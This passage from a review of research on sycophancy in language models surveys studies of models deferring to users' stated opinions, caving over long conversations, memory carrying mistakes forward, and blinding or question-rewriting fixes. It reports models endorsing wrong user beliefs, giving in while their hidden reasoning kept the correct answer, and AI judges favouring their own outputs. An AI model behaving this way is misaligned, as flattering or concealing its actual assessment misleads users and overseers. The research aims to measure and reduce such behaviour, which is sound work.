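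*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with a user's wrong and unsupported opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether users called themselves beginners or advanced changed this rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. In a simulated classroom, *Check My Work?* (2025) found that the assistant was much less likely to give the right answer to students who mentioned a wrong one, although these students most needed correcting.

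Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, found smaller effects on 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from real Chinese searches. Across three Chinese models, a user's wrong belief lowered the share of correct answers by at most 5.2 points. But the models could also answer "uncertain", and more answers changed than this net figure shows. DeepSeek, with its reasoning mode off, changed about 12% of its correct answers to the user's wrong one and another 18% to "uncertain". Other answers must have become correct at the same time, and a user's wrong opinion is no good reason for that, so some of the switching was probably random or a reaction against the user.

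Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often models change their answers when the user doesn't object. They removed the user's objection from a conversation in which the model had already answered, then asked for the answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers in one set of problems. Counting every change after an objection as a response to it would wrongly attribute these changes to the user's influence.

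Huang and Zhang also found that opinions sway a model most when it is unsure. An opposing opinion moved the model about 40 points more when its own answers to a repeated question were divided than when they were unanimous. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points over 240 moral questions, but by 91.7 points on the ten where it was most divided. House appraisals also leave room for judgement, so they may be more like those ten questions than like trivia.

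### Learning from a claim or deferring to the user

The matched-prompt measure has the same weakness as the comparison of two appraisers, because some of the change in the answer may be legitimate.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) added a third version of each question to separate learning from deference. Models estimated the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the question, then with a named third party's belief that it would happen, and then with the same belief in the user's own voice. The change from the first estimate to the second shows how much a model learns from anyone's claim, and the change from the second to the third shows how much further it moves because the claim is the user's.

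The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether a culture would accept it. The table gives the average shift towards the stated belief in log-odds. From a starting probability of 50%, a shift of 0.4 raises the probability to 60%, and a shift of 1.16 raises it to 76%.

| Model | Added by a third party's belief | Added when the belief was the user's |
|---|---|---|
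| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Every model shifted more toward the user's view than toward a third party's, and the difference was statistically significant. That difference varied widely as a share of the total shift. It was only about one fifth for GPT-4o mini, but almost the entire shift for the smallest Llama model.

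The separation isn't perfect. Atwell and colleagues point out that a question mentioning only one person's opinion may suggest that the user shares it, so the first step can include some deference. A user might also know more about a real problem than a stranger would, though nothing in these questions suggested that the user did.

Deferring to the user can even make an answer more accurate. Atwell and colleagues asked each model for the probabilities used in Bayes' rule and calculated what it should have concluded. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 40% chance, then is given evidence that is twice as likely if the outcome will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the chance should rise to 57%. If the model had moved only to 50%, a user's opinion that pushes it to 55% would reduce its error. If it had already moved to 65%, the same push would increase the error. The results followed this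 pattern, largely because of how the researchers sorted the cases. Still, the example shows why accuracy alone is a poor test of independence.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad questioned whether the user matters much at all. They argue that much sycophancy is a misuse of the assistant's necessary ability to revise its answers when the conversation supplies new information. Itai Shapira had also worked on the theorem about preference training.

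The researchers gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option and varied who endorsed it. The models followed the user more often than they followed an unnamed third party, as in BASIL, but they followed an expert or a textbook far more often than the user. They also followed a source more often when the question gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a professor each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answer mostly chose the professor's.

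In another test, which comes close to a firewall, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong belief moved the answers by about the same amount in both cases. A separate task confirmed that the models could interpret and act on the information about who would see their answers.

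An appraiser who confirms a price to keep a client should stop doing so once the client can no longer find out what the appraiser said. These models kept agreeing with the user even when the user could not find out their answers, so seeking the user's approval in that conversation does not explain the agreement. Preference training could still be the original cause if it created a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the answer.

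#### The cost of a less agreeable assistant

If sycophancy and useful updating have a common cause, reducing one may reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a suggestion when it came from the user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy. In half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. It adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 is much less sycophantic by the usual measure, but much of the difference is because it is less likely to change its answers in general.

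Opus 5 may simply have been more confident. To allow for this, Shapira and colleagues also tried to make individual models less sycophantic, for instance by instructing them not to defer to the user. The more an intervention reduced a model's agreement with the user, the more it also reduced the model's agreement with trustworthy sources (correlation of about 0.9).

They then looked for the cause inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they found 1,000 internal weights that supported it and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, even on new kinds of questions, and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of following reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Repeating the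 original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours appear to depend on only some of the same weights.

Atwell and colleagues report a more hopeful result in BASIL, where they trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent probability estimates. The user's extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12, while the influence of a third party rose from about zero to 0.66. The training made the model favor the user less without making it less responsive to other people, though it may now give their views too much weight.

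### Models that lean against the user

Some recent models resist users who ask for confirmation. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat or which job to take. One version of the question was neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?"), another asked for agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"), and a third sounded unsure ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). The models could answer only yes or no. Parikh tested both options of every decision so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out.

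Adding "right?" made 35 models agree significantly less than they did with the neutral question, and made 8 agree significantly more. Newer models within a family tended to resist more. But the result depended heavily on how Parikh worded the neutral question.

| Neutral question | Models saying yes to it | Average effect of "right?" | Significantly less agreement | Significantly more agreement |
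|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | −7.1 points | 35 models | 8 models |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | −1.4 points | 14 models | 12 models |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | −17.0 points | 81 models | 0 models |

A matched-prompt test therefore needs more than a version without the opinion. Several neutral versions are possible, and the choice between them can decide whether a model looks sycophantic, independent or contrary. (The second row covers 103 models, because three had gone out of service.)

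Comparing the two tags, "right?" and "maybe?", avoids this problem. In the first wording, "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" from 103 of the 106 models, by 27 points on average. When users said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 models. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less after "right?" than after the neutral question, but 14 points more after "maybe?".

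These models react against one way of asking for what the user wants but go along with others that carry the same information, so they have not learned to ignore the user's wishes. Parikh suggests that if developers trained models against requests phrased like this, a test using the same phrase would show an improvement that does not extend to other phrases. The test can't confirm that explanation. Because it uses a yes-or-no format, it also can't show whether a "no" means the model prefers the other name or declines to choose.

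*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compares a model's answers when the user leans towards an answer and when the user leans against it, so it needs no neutral version of the question. The score is positive when the model follows the user and negative when it does the opposite. All six models tested scored above zero on moral dilemmas. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.35 when users sounded certain, which means it said yes roughly half as often when they leaned towards yes as when they leaned towards no. The user's view still influences the answer when the score is negative, just as the contract price would still determine the valuation of an appraiser who always reported 5% below it.

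### How an opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces a stated opinion through three small open models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another.

The researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it answered a science question correctly. They then ran the question again with a wrong opinion added, and replaced the activity in one layer with the recording. If this restored the correct answer, the effect of the opinion must have passed through that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the replacement began to restore correct answers at about layer 12, but the model did not settle on an answer until after layer 16. The opinion had therefore biased the model while it was still working out its answer. Similarly,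 appraisers who knew the sale price chose worse comparables before they calculated any value.

In that model, a few early attention heads transmitted most of the information about the user's opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions that included no opinion. In the other two models, more heads were involved. Chen and colleagues did not report whether the altered models could still accept a good correction, and the pruning experiment gives reason to doubt that they could.

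When the user asked only "Are you sure?", a different set of attention heads suppressed the original answer. This may explain why Huang and Zhang found almost no relationship between how far a model moved when the user stated an opposing view and how far it moved when the user only disputed its answer. GPT-5 mini moved most when the user stated an opposing view, by 38.1 points, but moved only 4.7 points when the user disputed its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively.

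### When the user hopes for a number

Most of these experiments offer a few fixed answers, whereas a valuation can also move part of the way towards a target. There is less evidence on numerical answers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes probability problems in which the user suggested a wrong figure, chosen to match a mistake people often make. Every model did worse, and some of the strongest reasoners, including DeepSeek V3.2, became highly vulnerable when a plausible argument came with the figure.

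A number can anchor a model's estimate even when nobody wants the estimate to match it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises research by Owusu and Feldman in which anchors shifted the estimates of models with low confidence, even when their original estimates were accurate. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that when recent models bargained over a price, the final price tracked the first proposal. This is weaker evidence of anchoring, because an opening offer can reveal what the other side will accept.

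*On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) found that language models' estimates of house prices came close to those of conventional statistical models, though the price ranges they gave were too narrow. Its research questions covered accuracy but not the influence of a client's hopes. Researchers could test that influence by giving a model the same comparable sales and the same $300,000 figure each time, but describing the figure as the price a seller hopes for, the price a buyer fears or an unrelated number. If anchoring is the only influence, the model's estimate should be the same under all three descriptions.

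### Long conversations

At Washington Mutual, loan officers could challenge the same appraisal several times. Users can freely do the same with an assistant's answer. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had another AI model play a stubborn, mistaken user who made a new argument in every turn, for up to 25 turns. The conversation ended early if the assistant asserted the user's false belief as its own view.

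The table gives the share of conversations in which each assistant had given in. Each question in one set of 100 contained a factual error, and each question in the other set contained an implied stereotype.

| Model | Factual error, 5 turns | Factual error, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
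| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The factual figures include 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, including its own.

A short test misses many failures, but the table does not show that assistants become more likely to give in as a conversation goes on. An assistant with a constant 5% chance of giving in at each turn would do so in 23% of conversations within 5 turns and 72% within 25. The risk at each turn seems to have fallen. Between turns 5 and 10, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on 27% of the factual questions on which it had not already done so. Between turns 20 and 25, the figure was only 17%, probably because it had already given in on the questions where it was easiest to sway.

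Tang and colleagues analysed replies in which the model gave in and its written reasoning was available. In 50% to 89% of these replies, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the correction was missing from the reply. That is hard to describe as updating on new information. Persistent pressure may therefore produce a different failure from a single stated opinion.

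The simulated user was always wrong, so an assistant that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. *FIGS* (2026) makes the same objection to SYCON Bench, an earlier five-round test that counts both resisting empty pressure and rejecting a good reason as success.

### What an assistant learns about its user

For an AI assistant, the closest counterpart to a long client relationship is a history of conversations with one user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

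Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
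| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Some of the increase in the table had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the profiles' content. GPT-4.1 Mini had written the chatbot's side of every history, so the other models were given replies from an unusually agreeable assistant.

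Knowledge of the user mattered more for politics. When two of the models explained policies, their explanations moved closer to a student's views only if the model could infer those views from the history.

Memory can also carry a specific mistake forward. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that when an assistant has memory, a user's belief can affect a later answer without being restated. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then tested whether models that had known the right answer switched to the answer the misconception implied. They compared models that read the whole conversation with models that received notes from one of three commercial memory systems.

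On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation and 18% to 41% when given the notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with the worst system. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The notes tended to include what the user believed and omit the assistant's correction. With one system, Mem0, switching was almost the same whether the assistant had supported or criticised the user's mistake, but it fell from 42% to 7% when the user had admitted the mistake. An appraisal file would mislead the next appraiser in the same way if it kept every figure the client had asked for but left out the appraiser's reasons for refusing.

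*The Price of Agreement* (2026) found a similar difference in financial tasks. Direct objections from the user reduced performance modestly, while personal information that pointed to a wrong answer reduced it a lot. *Memadapter* (2026) cites work by Mao and colleagues showing that agreement can build up over successive sessions through memory.

### Clearing the memory or switching the model

Clearing an assistant's memory, like appointing a new valuer and withholding the old file, should undo whatever the history added. Based on Jain and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of sycophantic replies would fall from about 75% to 30%. GPT-4.1 Mini's rate would still be 73%, because it was that high without any history.

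Clearing an assistant's conversation history leaves the same evaluator in place. Rotating human evaluators brings in someone with different habits, but another copy of the same model has had the same training, so it has the same tendency to agree. The user can also restate their opinion in the first line of the new conversation.

Clearing everything also removes information that can help. In Bensal and colleagues' experiments, when the user's recorded beliefs were right, memory corrected 72% to 87% of the models' initial mistakes on moral questions. Keeping the whole conversation, including the assistant's objections, avoided most of the harm for GPT-5.2. For this problem, giving the evaluator a more complete record may work better than bringing in a new evaluator.

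Switching to a different model is closer to real rotation because the training differs, and it can make a large difference. On one measure of deference, *Pander Score* (2026) gives recent models scores from +12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +84 for Grok-4-1-fast. But a user can't just pick the most independent model, because Huang and Zhang found that the ranking changes with the kind of pressure, and a model that resists the user may also resist good evidence. Some weaknesses are also shared by nearly all models. Parikh's 106 models came from more than twenty developers, and 105 of them agreed more once the user had announced a decision.

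A new model may also have different standards. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose essay marks matched human marks equally well could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A student whose mark falls after a switch to a new model can't tell whether that model is more independent or just stricter.

British valuation firms have to leave when their term ends, but users decide when to change assistants and which one to try next. A user who asks several models and keeps the answer they like best acts like a bond issuer shopping for a rating.

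## Experiments on hiding the user's view from the assistant

An appraiser who has read the contract price cannot forget it, but someone can delete the user's opinion from a request to an AI assistant and send the rest to a fresh copy of the same model that has not received that opinion.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared this kind of blinding with asking a model to disregard which side the user is on. They used 60 disputes between two people, over things such as an overhanging tree, a loan, an inheritance or dirty dishes in a shared flat. Each dispute had two accounts of the same facts, one from each person's point of view.

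Every prompt contained both accounts in full, labelled one as the user's side and the other as the opponent's, and asked the model to choose between them. Swapping the labels and the order of the accounts gave four versions of each dispute, 240 prompts in all. The text was otherwise identical, so a model that judged only the arguments would support the same person whichever side was labelled as the user's.

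Both models favored the user's side on average. Christian and Mazor measured support in log-odds, where zero means an even chance and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. When a side became the user's, GPT-4.1's support for it rose by an average of 9.34, and that of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose by 16.10. In an evenly balanced dispute, a shift of 9.34 would raise the chance that GPT-4.1 backs a given person from about 1% to 99%.

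Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the user in most but leaned against them in a minority. An average hides such cases, and Christian and Mazor point out that a bias against one user does not make up for a bias towards another.

### Asking the assistant to ignore the user

Christian and Mazor then added one of three instructions to the question. One told the model to ignore the fact that one of the parties was the user, and another told it to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user. The third began, "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor".

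Qwen still favoured the user by more than 11 points of log-odds under every instruction. The first two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias but left it significant, at between 2.5 and 6.6 points. The third biased GPT-4.1 against the user, with an average shift of −5.94. In an evenly balanced dispute, it would then have only about a 5% chance of siding with the user.

An instruction like this gives the direction of the correction but not its size. To correct by the right amount, the model would need an accurate estimate of the answer it would have given without the information. A second experiment by Christian and Mazor suggests that models are bad at estimating this.

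The experiment used 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Some versions of each decision mentioned the person's race and gender, and a blind version left them out. GPT-4.1's answers to the versions that mentioned them differed from its answers to the blind version by an average of 3.85 points. The difference rose to 4.64 when GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided without knowing them.

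Christian and Mazor also put a redacted version of the scenario into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. GPT-4.1's answers still differed from the blind answers by 7.25 points. Average differences between racial groups and between men and women were no longer significant, so someone who tested only group averages would have concluded that the method worked.

Instructions have looked more effective in other tests. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) told nine open models to judge independently when answering personal and moral questions, and sycophancy tended to fall. But in two of the three sets of questions, users were either in the wrong according to an online community or making an unsupported claim. A model that had swung against its users, as GPT-4.1 did, would therefore have scored well.

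Liu and colleagues tried instructing their Chinese models not to be sycophantic. In some settings, this reduced the share of correct answers that the models changed to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, the instruction also led DeepSeek and another model, Doubao, to answer "uncertain" to about a fifth of the questions they had got right despite the user's wrong belief.

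*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested several methods of discouraging agreement, some applied in training and some when the model answers. It often found the same trade-off as Shapira and colleagues, in which models became better at resisting unsupported pressure but worse at accepting real corrections. Blinding has a narrower drawback, because it removes one piece of information and leaves the model's response to all other evidence unchanged.

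### A second opinion from a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor gave each of the two models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. In the main test, the researchers wrote the redacted prompt, replacing the labels for the user and the opponent with randomly lettered ones such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The original model, whose context still showed which side the user was on, received the copy's verdict and gave the final answer.

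Qwen deferred to its copy 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%. This left much less sycophancy than any instruction alone, but some remained in every condition.

Both models deferred more often when the copy sided with the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that did not, while Qwen accepted 94% and 89%. The difference was statistically significant under all but one of the instructions for each model. Qwen's overall rate of 85% cannot be an average of 94% and 89%, so the paper's figures must cover different sets of cases or contain an error.

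Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had seen an unbiased verdict and overruled it in the user's favour. But the models may simply have combined the copy's verdict with their own biased reading of the dispute. When both favoured the user, the models had no reason to overrule the copy, so they would overrule verdicts against the user more often even if they had no intention of pleasing anyone.

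Whichever explanation is right, the developer can avoid the problem by giving the user the copy's verdict directly. The copy never sees who is asking, so the user's side cannot influence its verdict. Letting the original model decide is like hiring an appraiser who doesn't know the contract price, then letting a colleague who does know it change the valuation.

The models were also poor at blinding themselves. In the disputes, Qwen almost never consulted a copy unprompted. GPT-4.1 did so about 20% to 70% of the time, depending on the instruction, but its calls often left out necessary information. In the decisions about people, two instructions prompted most of GPT-4.1's calls to a copy. Under those instructions, its prompts to the copy never stated the person's race or gender outright, but 18% to 33% of them contained gendered pronouns.

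Both models had to answer in one word, which may exaggerate the bias. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models without room to finish reasoning tended to change their answers when users challenged them, whether the answers were right or wrong. With more room, they corrected mistakes more often than they gave up correct answers. A full reply to one of the disputes might similarly depend less on who is asking.

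### Turning a claim into a question

A more practical way to hide an opinion is to rewrite it as a question. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They began with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no settled answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The questions covered hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine.

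For each question, the researchers wrote ten statements, half making the claim and half denying it. Some were plain assertions, while others were presented as a belief or firm conviction of either "I" or "the user". The researchers put the resulting 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times each. Two AI models then scored every response from 0 to 15 on features such as flattery, excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement.

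Responses to statements scored higher than responses to questions, which scored close to zero. Dubois and colleagues report a gap of 24 percentage points, or 3.6 points out of 15. More than nine in ten prompts were statements, so a gap that large is hard to reconcile with the median score of 1. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

Scores also rose with the user's certainty. The estimated odds of a higher score were about 2.4 times as great for a belief as for a plain statement, but only about 10% greater for a conviction than for a belief. Saying "I" instead of "the user" raised the odds by about 25%. Most of the increase therefore came from presenting the claim as someone's belief.

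Dubois and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce the effect. In the first, the assistant repeated the user's statement and responded "without being sycophantic". In the second, it rewrote the statement as a question and answered the question. In the third, a separate model did the rewriting and passed only the question to the assistant. The table shows their estimates converted to odds of a higher sycophancy score, with an untreated statement set to 1.

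| What the assistant did | Odds of a higher score |
|---|---|
| Responded to the statement as written | 1.00 |
| Responded after an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
| Rewrote the statement as a question, then answered it | 0.38 |
| Answered a question written by a separate model | 0.19 |

The separate model is an intermediary that withholds the user's statement from the assistant, unlike an AMC that forwards the sales contract to the appraiser. When the assistant does the rewriting itself, it has already read the statement, like an appraiser who reads the contract and then copies out the order without the price. Rewriting by the assistant helped more than the plain instruction, but only about 1.5 times as much, measured in log-odds.

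Some of the improvement comes from how the responses were scored. A question states no opinion, so the response has less opportunity to agree excessively or avoid disagreement. The scores do not show how often the substance of the advice changed, and accuracy could not be tested because the questions had no correct answers. Christian and Mazor's disputes do show changes in substance, because they measured which side the model chose.

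A rewritten question may also keep traces of the original opinion. If a user believes that couples with the same mother tongue do *not* have stronger bonds, for example, the rewritten question could easily contain the word "not". The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a shorter summary of the work, reports that prompts written as questions from the start scored lowest, below even those the separate model had rewritten.

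The summary advises developers to add a rewriting instruction to the assistant's standing instructions. This is the weaker version, in which the assistant still sees the original statement, but it is cheaper because it needs no second model. Dubois and colleagues also warn that automatic rewriting could change what users mean or remove reassurance they reasonably want.

### "I believe" and "the user believes"

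Dubois and colleagues also had the assistant change "I believe" to "the user believes" before responding. This reduced the odds of a higher sycophancy score by only about a fifth, while a plain instruction not to be sycophantic halved them.

*When Truth Is Overridden* found a more noticeable effect from switching to the third person. Across seven small open models answering factual questions, sycophancy was 13.6% higher on average when the opinion was in the first person. But its third-person versions attributed the opinion to someone else, such as a professor, whereas "the user believes" still identifies the opinion as the user's and so hides almost nothing. The models and measures also differed, so the two results do not conflict.

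Wording matters in other ways too. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, adding a correct or an incorrect opinion phrased in 21 ways. A wrong opinion lowered accuracy the most when the user wrote "we think", as if the model shared it. Accuracy fell to 28%, 29 percentage points lower than with no opinion. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Claiming expertise made little difference, as did saying that the user would evaluate the response.

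Third-person wording has also had mixed results outside sycophancy. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had models play survey respondents, and the models tended to give socially approved answers. Changing only the wording, to ask what "this respondent" would think, reliably reduced that tendency in two of three models. Instructions to be sincere or to reason analytically had no systematic benefit.

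Attributing an opinion to someone else still leaves the opinion in the request. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the user's stance, such as "I think you are wrong", from the answer the user proposed. For short factual questions, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect on the assistant's answers. Someone who wants to hide a target figure therefore has to remove the number as well as the words that show who wants it.

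### When the content gives the author away

Blinding can also fail when the remaining text reveals the hidden information. Developers often use AI models to judge the answers of other models, and these judges tend to favour their own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce this bias by disguising who wrote each answer.

Five models answered questions about long texts, then judged pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong. The answers weren't labelled by author, but the stronger models still overrated their own. DeepSeek-V3 judged its answers better than those of other models 73% of the time, when the true figure was 66%. Models were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers if they could recognise those answers as theirs.

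Replacing two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms made it harder for the judge to recognise and reduced this preference. The same changes had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the edits had not simply made the answers worse.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite its rival's answer in the judge's own style. They expected the preference to shrink again once the styles matched, but it returned. The two answers still reached different conclusions, and the judge favoured the one it agreed with. Hiding the author can remove a preference for the author, but it can't stop the judge from favouring a conclusion it agrees with.

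Content can reveal a human author too. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a model the title and abstract of a scientific paper and asked which of five researchers in the field had written it. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 human researchers. Random guessing would give 20%, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the human result is suspiciously low. The author was harder to identify when the other candidates worked on more closely related topics.

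An assistant may be able to identify a user's side in the same way. Christian and Mazor included both sides' accounts in every prompt, so replacing the labels was enough to hide which side was the user's, but most users give only their own account. If a request about a family quarrel describes one person's feelings in detail and the other's only from the outside, deleting the word "my" will not hide who is asking.

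#### Judges who can see what others said

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested whether an AI judge rates an answer differently when it can see other opinions. A model answered a question, read the opinions of six simulated people, and answered again. Judges then rated the final answer twice, once with the opinions hidden and once with them shown.

The opinions changed the ratings of identical answers, but not in the same direction for every judge. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, one judge rated answers higher when shown correct opinions and lower when shown wrong ones. Four judges did the opposite, and a sixth judge's ratings barely changed. A developer therefore cannot correct all the judges' ratings by the same fixed amount, but hiding the opinions works for any judge.

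However, hiding the opinions did not make the judges accurate. On average, they gave 3.91 out of 5 to answers the researchers knew were right and 2.32 to answers they knew were wrong. Giving judges the correct answer as a reference more than doubled the gap, with averages of 4.90 and 1.60. Blinding removes one source of error, but an evaluator also needs good evidence about the question.

### Newer models

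The two main experiments used models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o) and 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Nobody appears to have repeated the tests of a blinded copy or a separate rewriting model on 2026 models, but newer experiments show when a user's opinion still matters.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question, and the user then pushed a particular answer for three turns. The models ended up endorsing a wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about facts that were easy to check. The rate was 29.7% for logic puzzles in which the user's answer was hard to refute. Models endorsed the user's preference 77% of the time for personal choices, which have no correct answer.

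On the hard puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the puzzle themselves and 3.5% when they could. The two models retested with maximum reasoning no longer gave in on any of them. For problems with a checkable answer, more reasoning may therefore provide much of the benefit of blinding. It may help less with a valuation, where no calculation can prove the user's figure wrong.

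Yang and colleagues advise users to state the question and leave out their preferred answer. They did not test that advice directly, because every conversation began with a neutral question.

Recent results also conflict on how a user's certainty affects the assistant's answers. Seo and colleagues, like Dubois and colleagues, found that a confident opinion had more influence than a hesitant one. But the models Parikh tested agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Under one wording, adding "right?" made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 percentage points more often and made the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol agree 28 points less often. "Correct?" had much the same effect as "right?".

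Yes-or-no questions may explain part of the conflict, because a model can agree that either of two names is "maybe" the better choice. Sounding less certain makes some models more agreeable, so users cannot rely on it to get an independent answer. Leaving the opinion out should help whether a model tends to follow the user's opinion or resist it.

### An owner who hopes for $2 million

Suppose the owner of a plumbing company tells an assistant that the business is surely worth $2 million. The company made a profit of $400,000 last year, and similar companies have sold for about four times their annual profit, which suggests a value of $1.6 million. If seeing the owner's figure moves the assistant's estimate halfway towards it, the assistant will answer $1.8 million.

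Rewriting the claim as a question might produce "Is this company worth $2 million?", which hides the owner's conviction but keeps the target figure. A properly redacted request would ask what a plumbing company with $400,000 in profit would sell for, given the prices of similar companies. It would also leave out that the person asking is the seller, because that suggests they want a high value.

The rewriting model would also have to look for less obvious clues. If the owner mentions that the sale must repay a $500,000 loan and leave $1.5 million for retirement, the assistant can work out that the owner needs at least $2 million. But the rewriting model must not remove all mention of the company's debts, because a buyer who takes them on will pay less for the business.

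If the $2 million is only what the owner needs for retirement, hiding it loses no useful information. But it might be what a competitor offered last month, which would make it evidence about the market. If that offer deserves as much weight as the prices of similar companies, the best estimate is $1.8 million, and the redacted request produces an answer $200,000 too low. The owner might then accept a bad offer.

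The experiments show the same drawback. Seo and colleagues found that every model was most accurate when the user supplied a correct opinion, so a system that removes all opinions loses that benefit while preventing the harm from wrong ones.

The rewriting model could instead tell the assistant only that a competitor has offered $2 million, leaving out the owner's hope. This preserves the evidence, but the assistant sees the number again and may give it too much weight. The owner could also describe a hope as an offer, and the rewriting model couldn't check.

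A better solution is to ask twice. The assistant first values the company without the figure and records $1.6 million. It then learns about the offer, including who made it and on what terms, and explains any revision. An increase to $1.8 million would be reasonable if the offer deserves equal weight, while a jump to $2 million would need a better explanation. Guerra and colleagues similarly suggest that AI judges rate an answer blind and then report whether the other opinions changed their rating. The recorded $1.6 million serves as a baseline, just as Eriksen and colleagues used appraisals made before there was a contract price.

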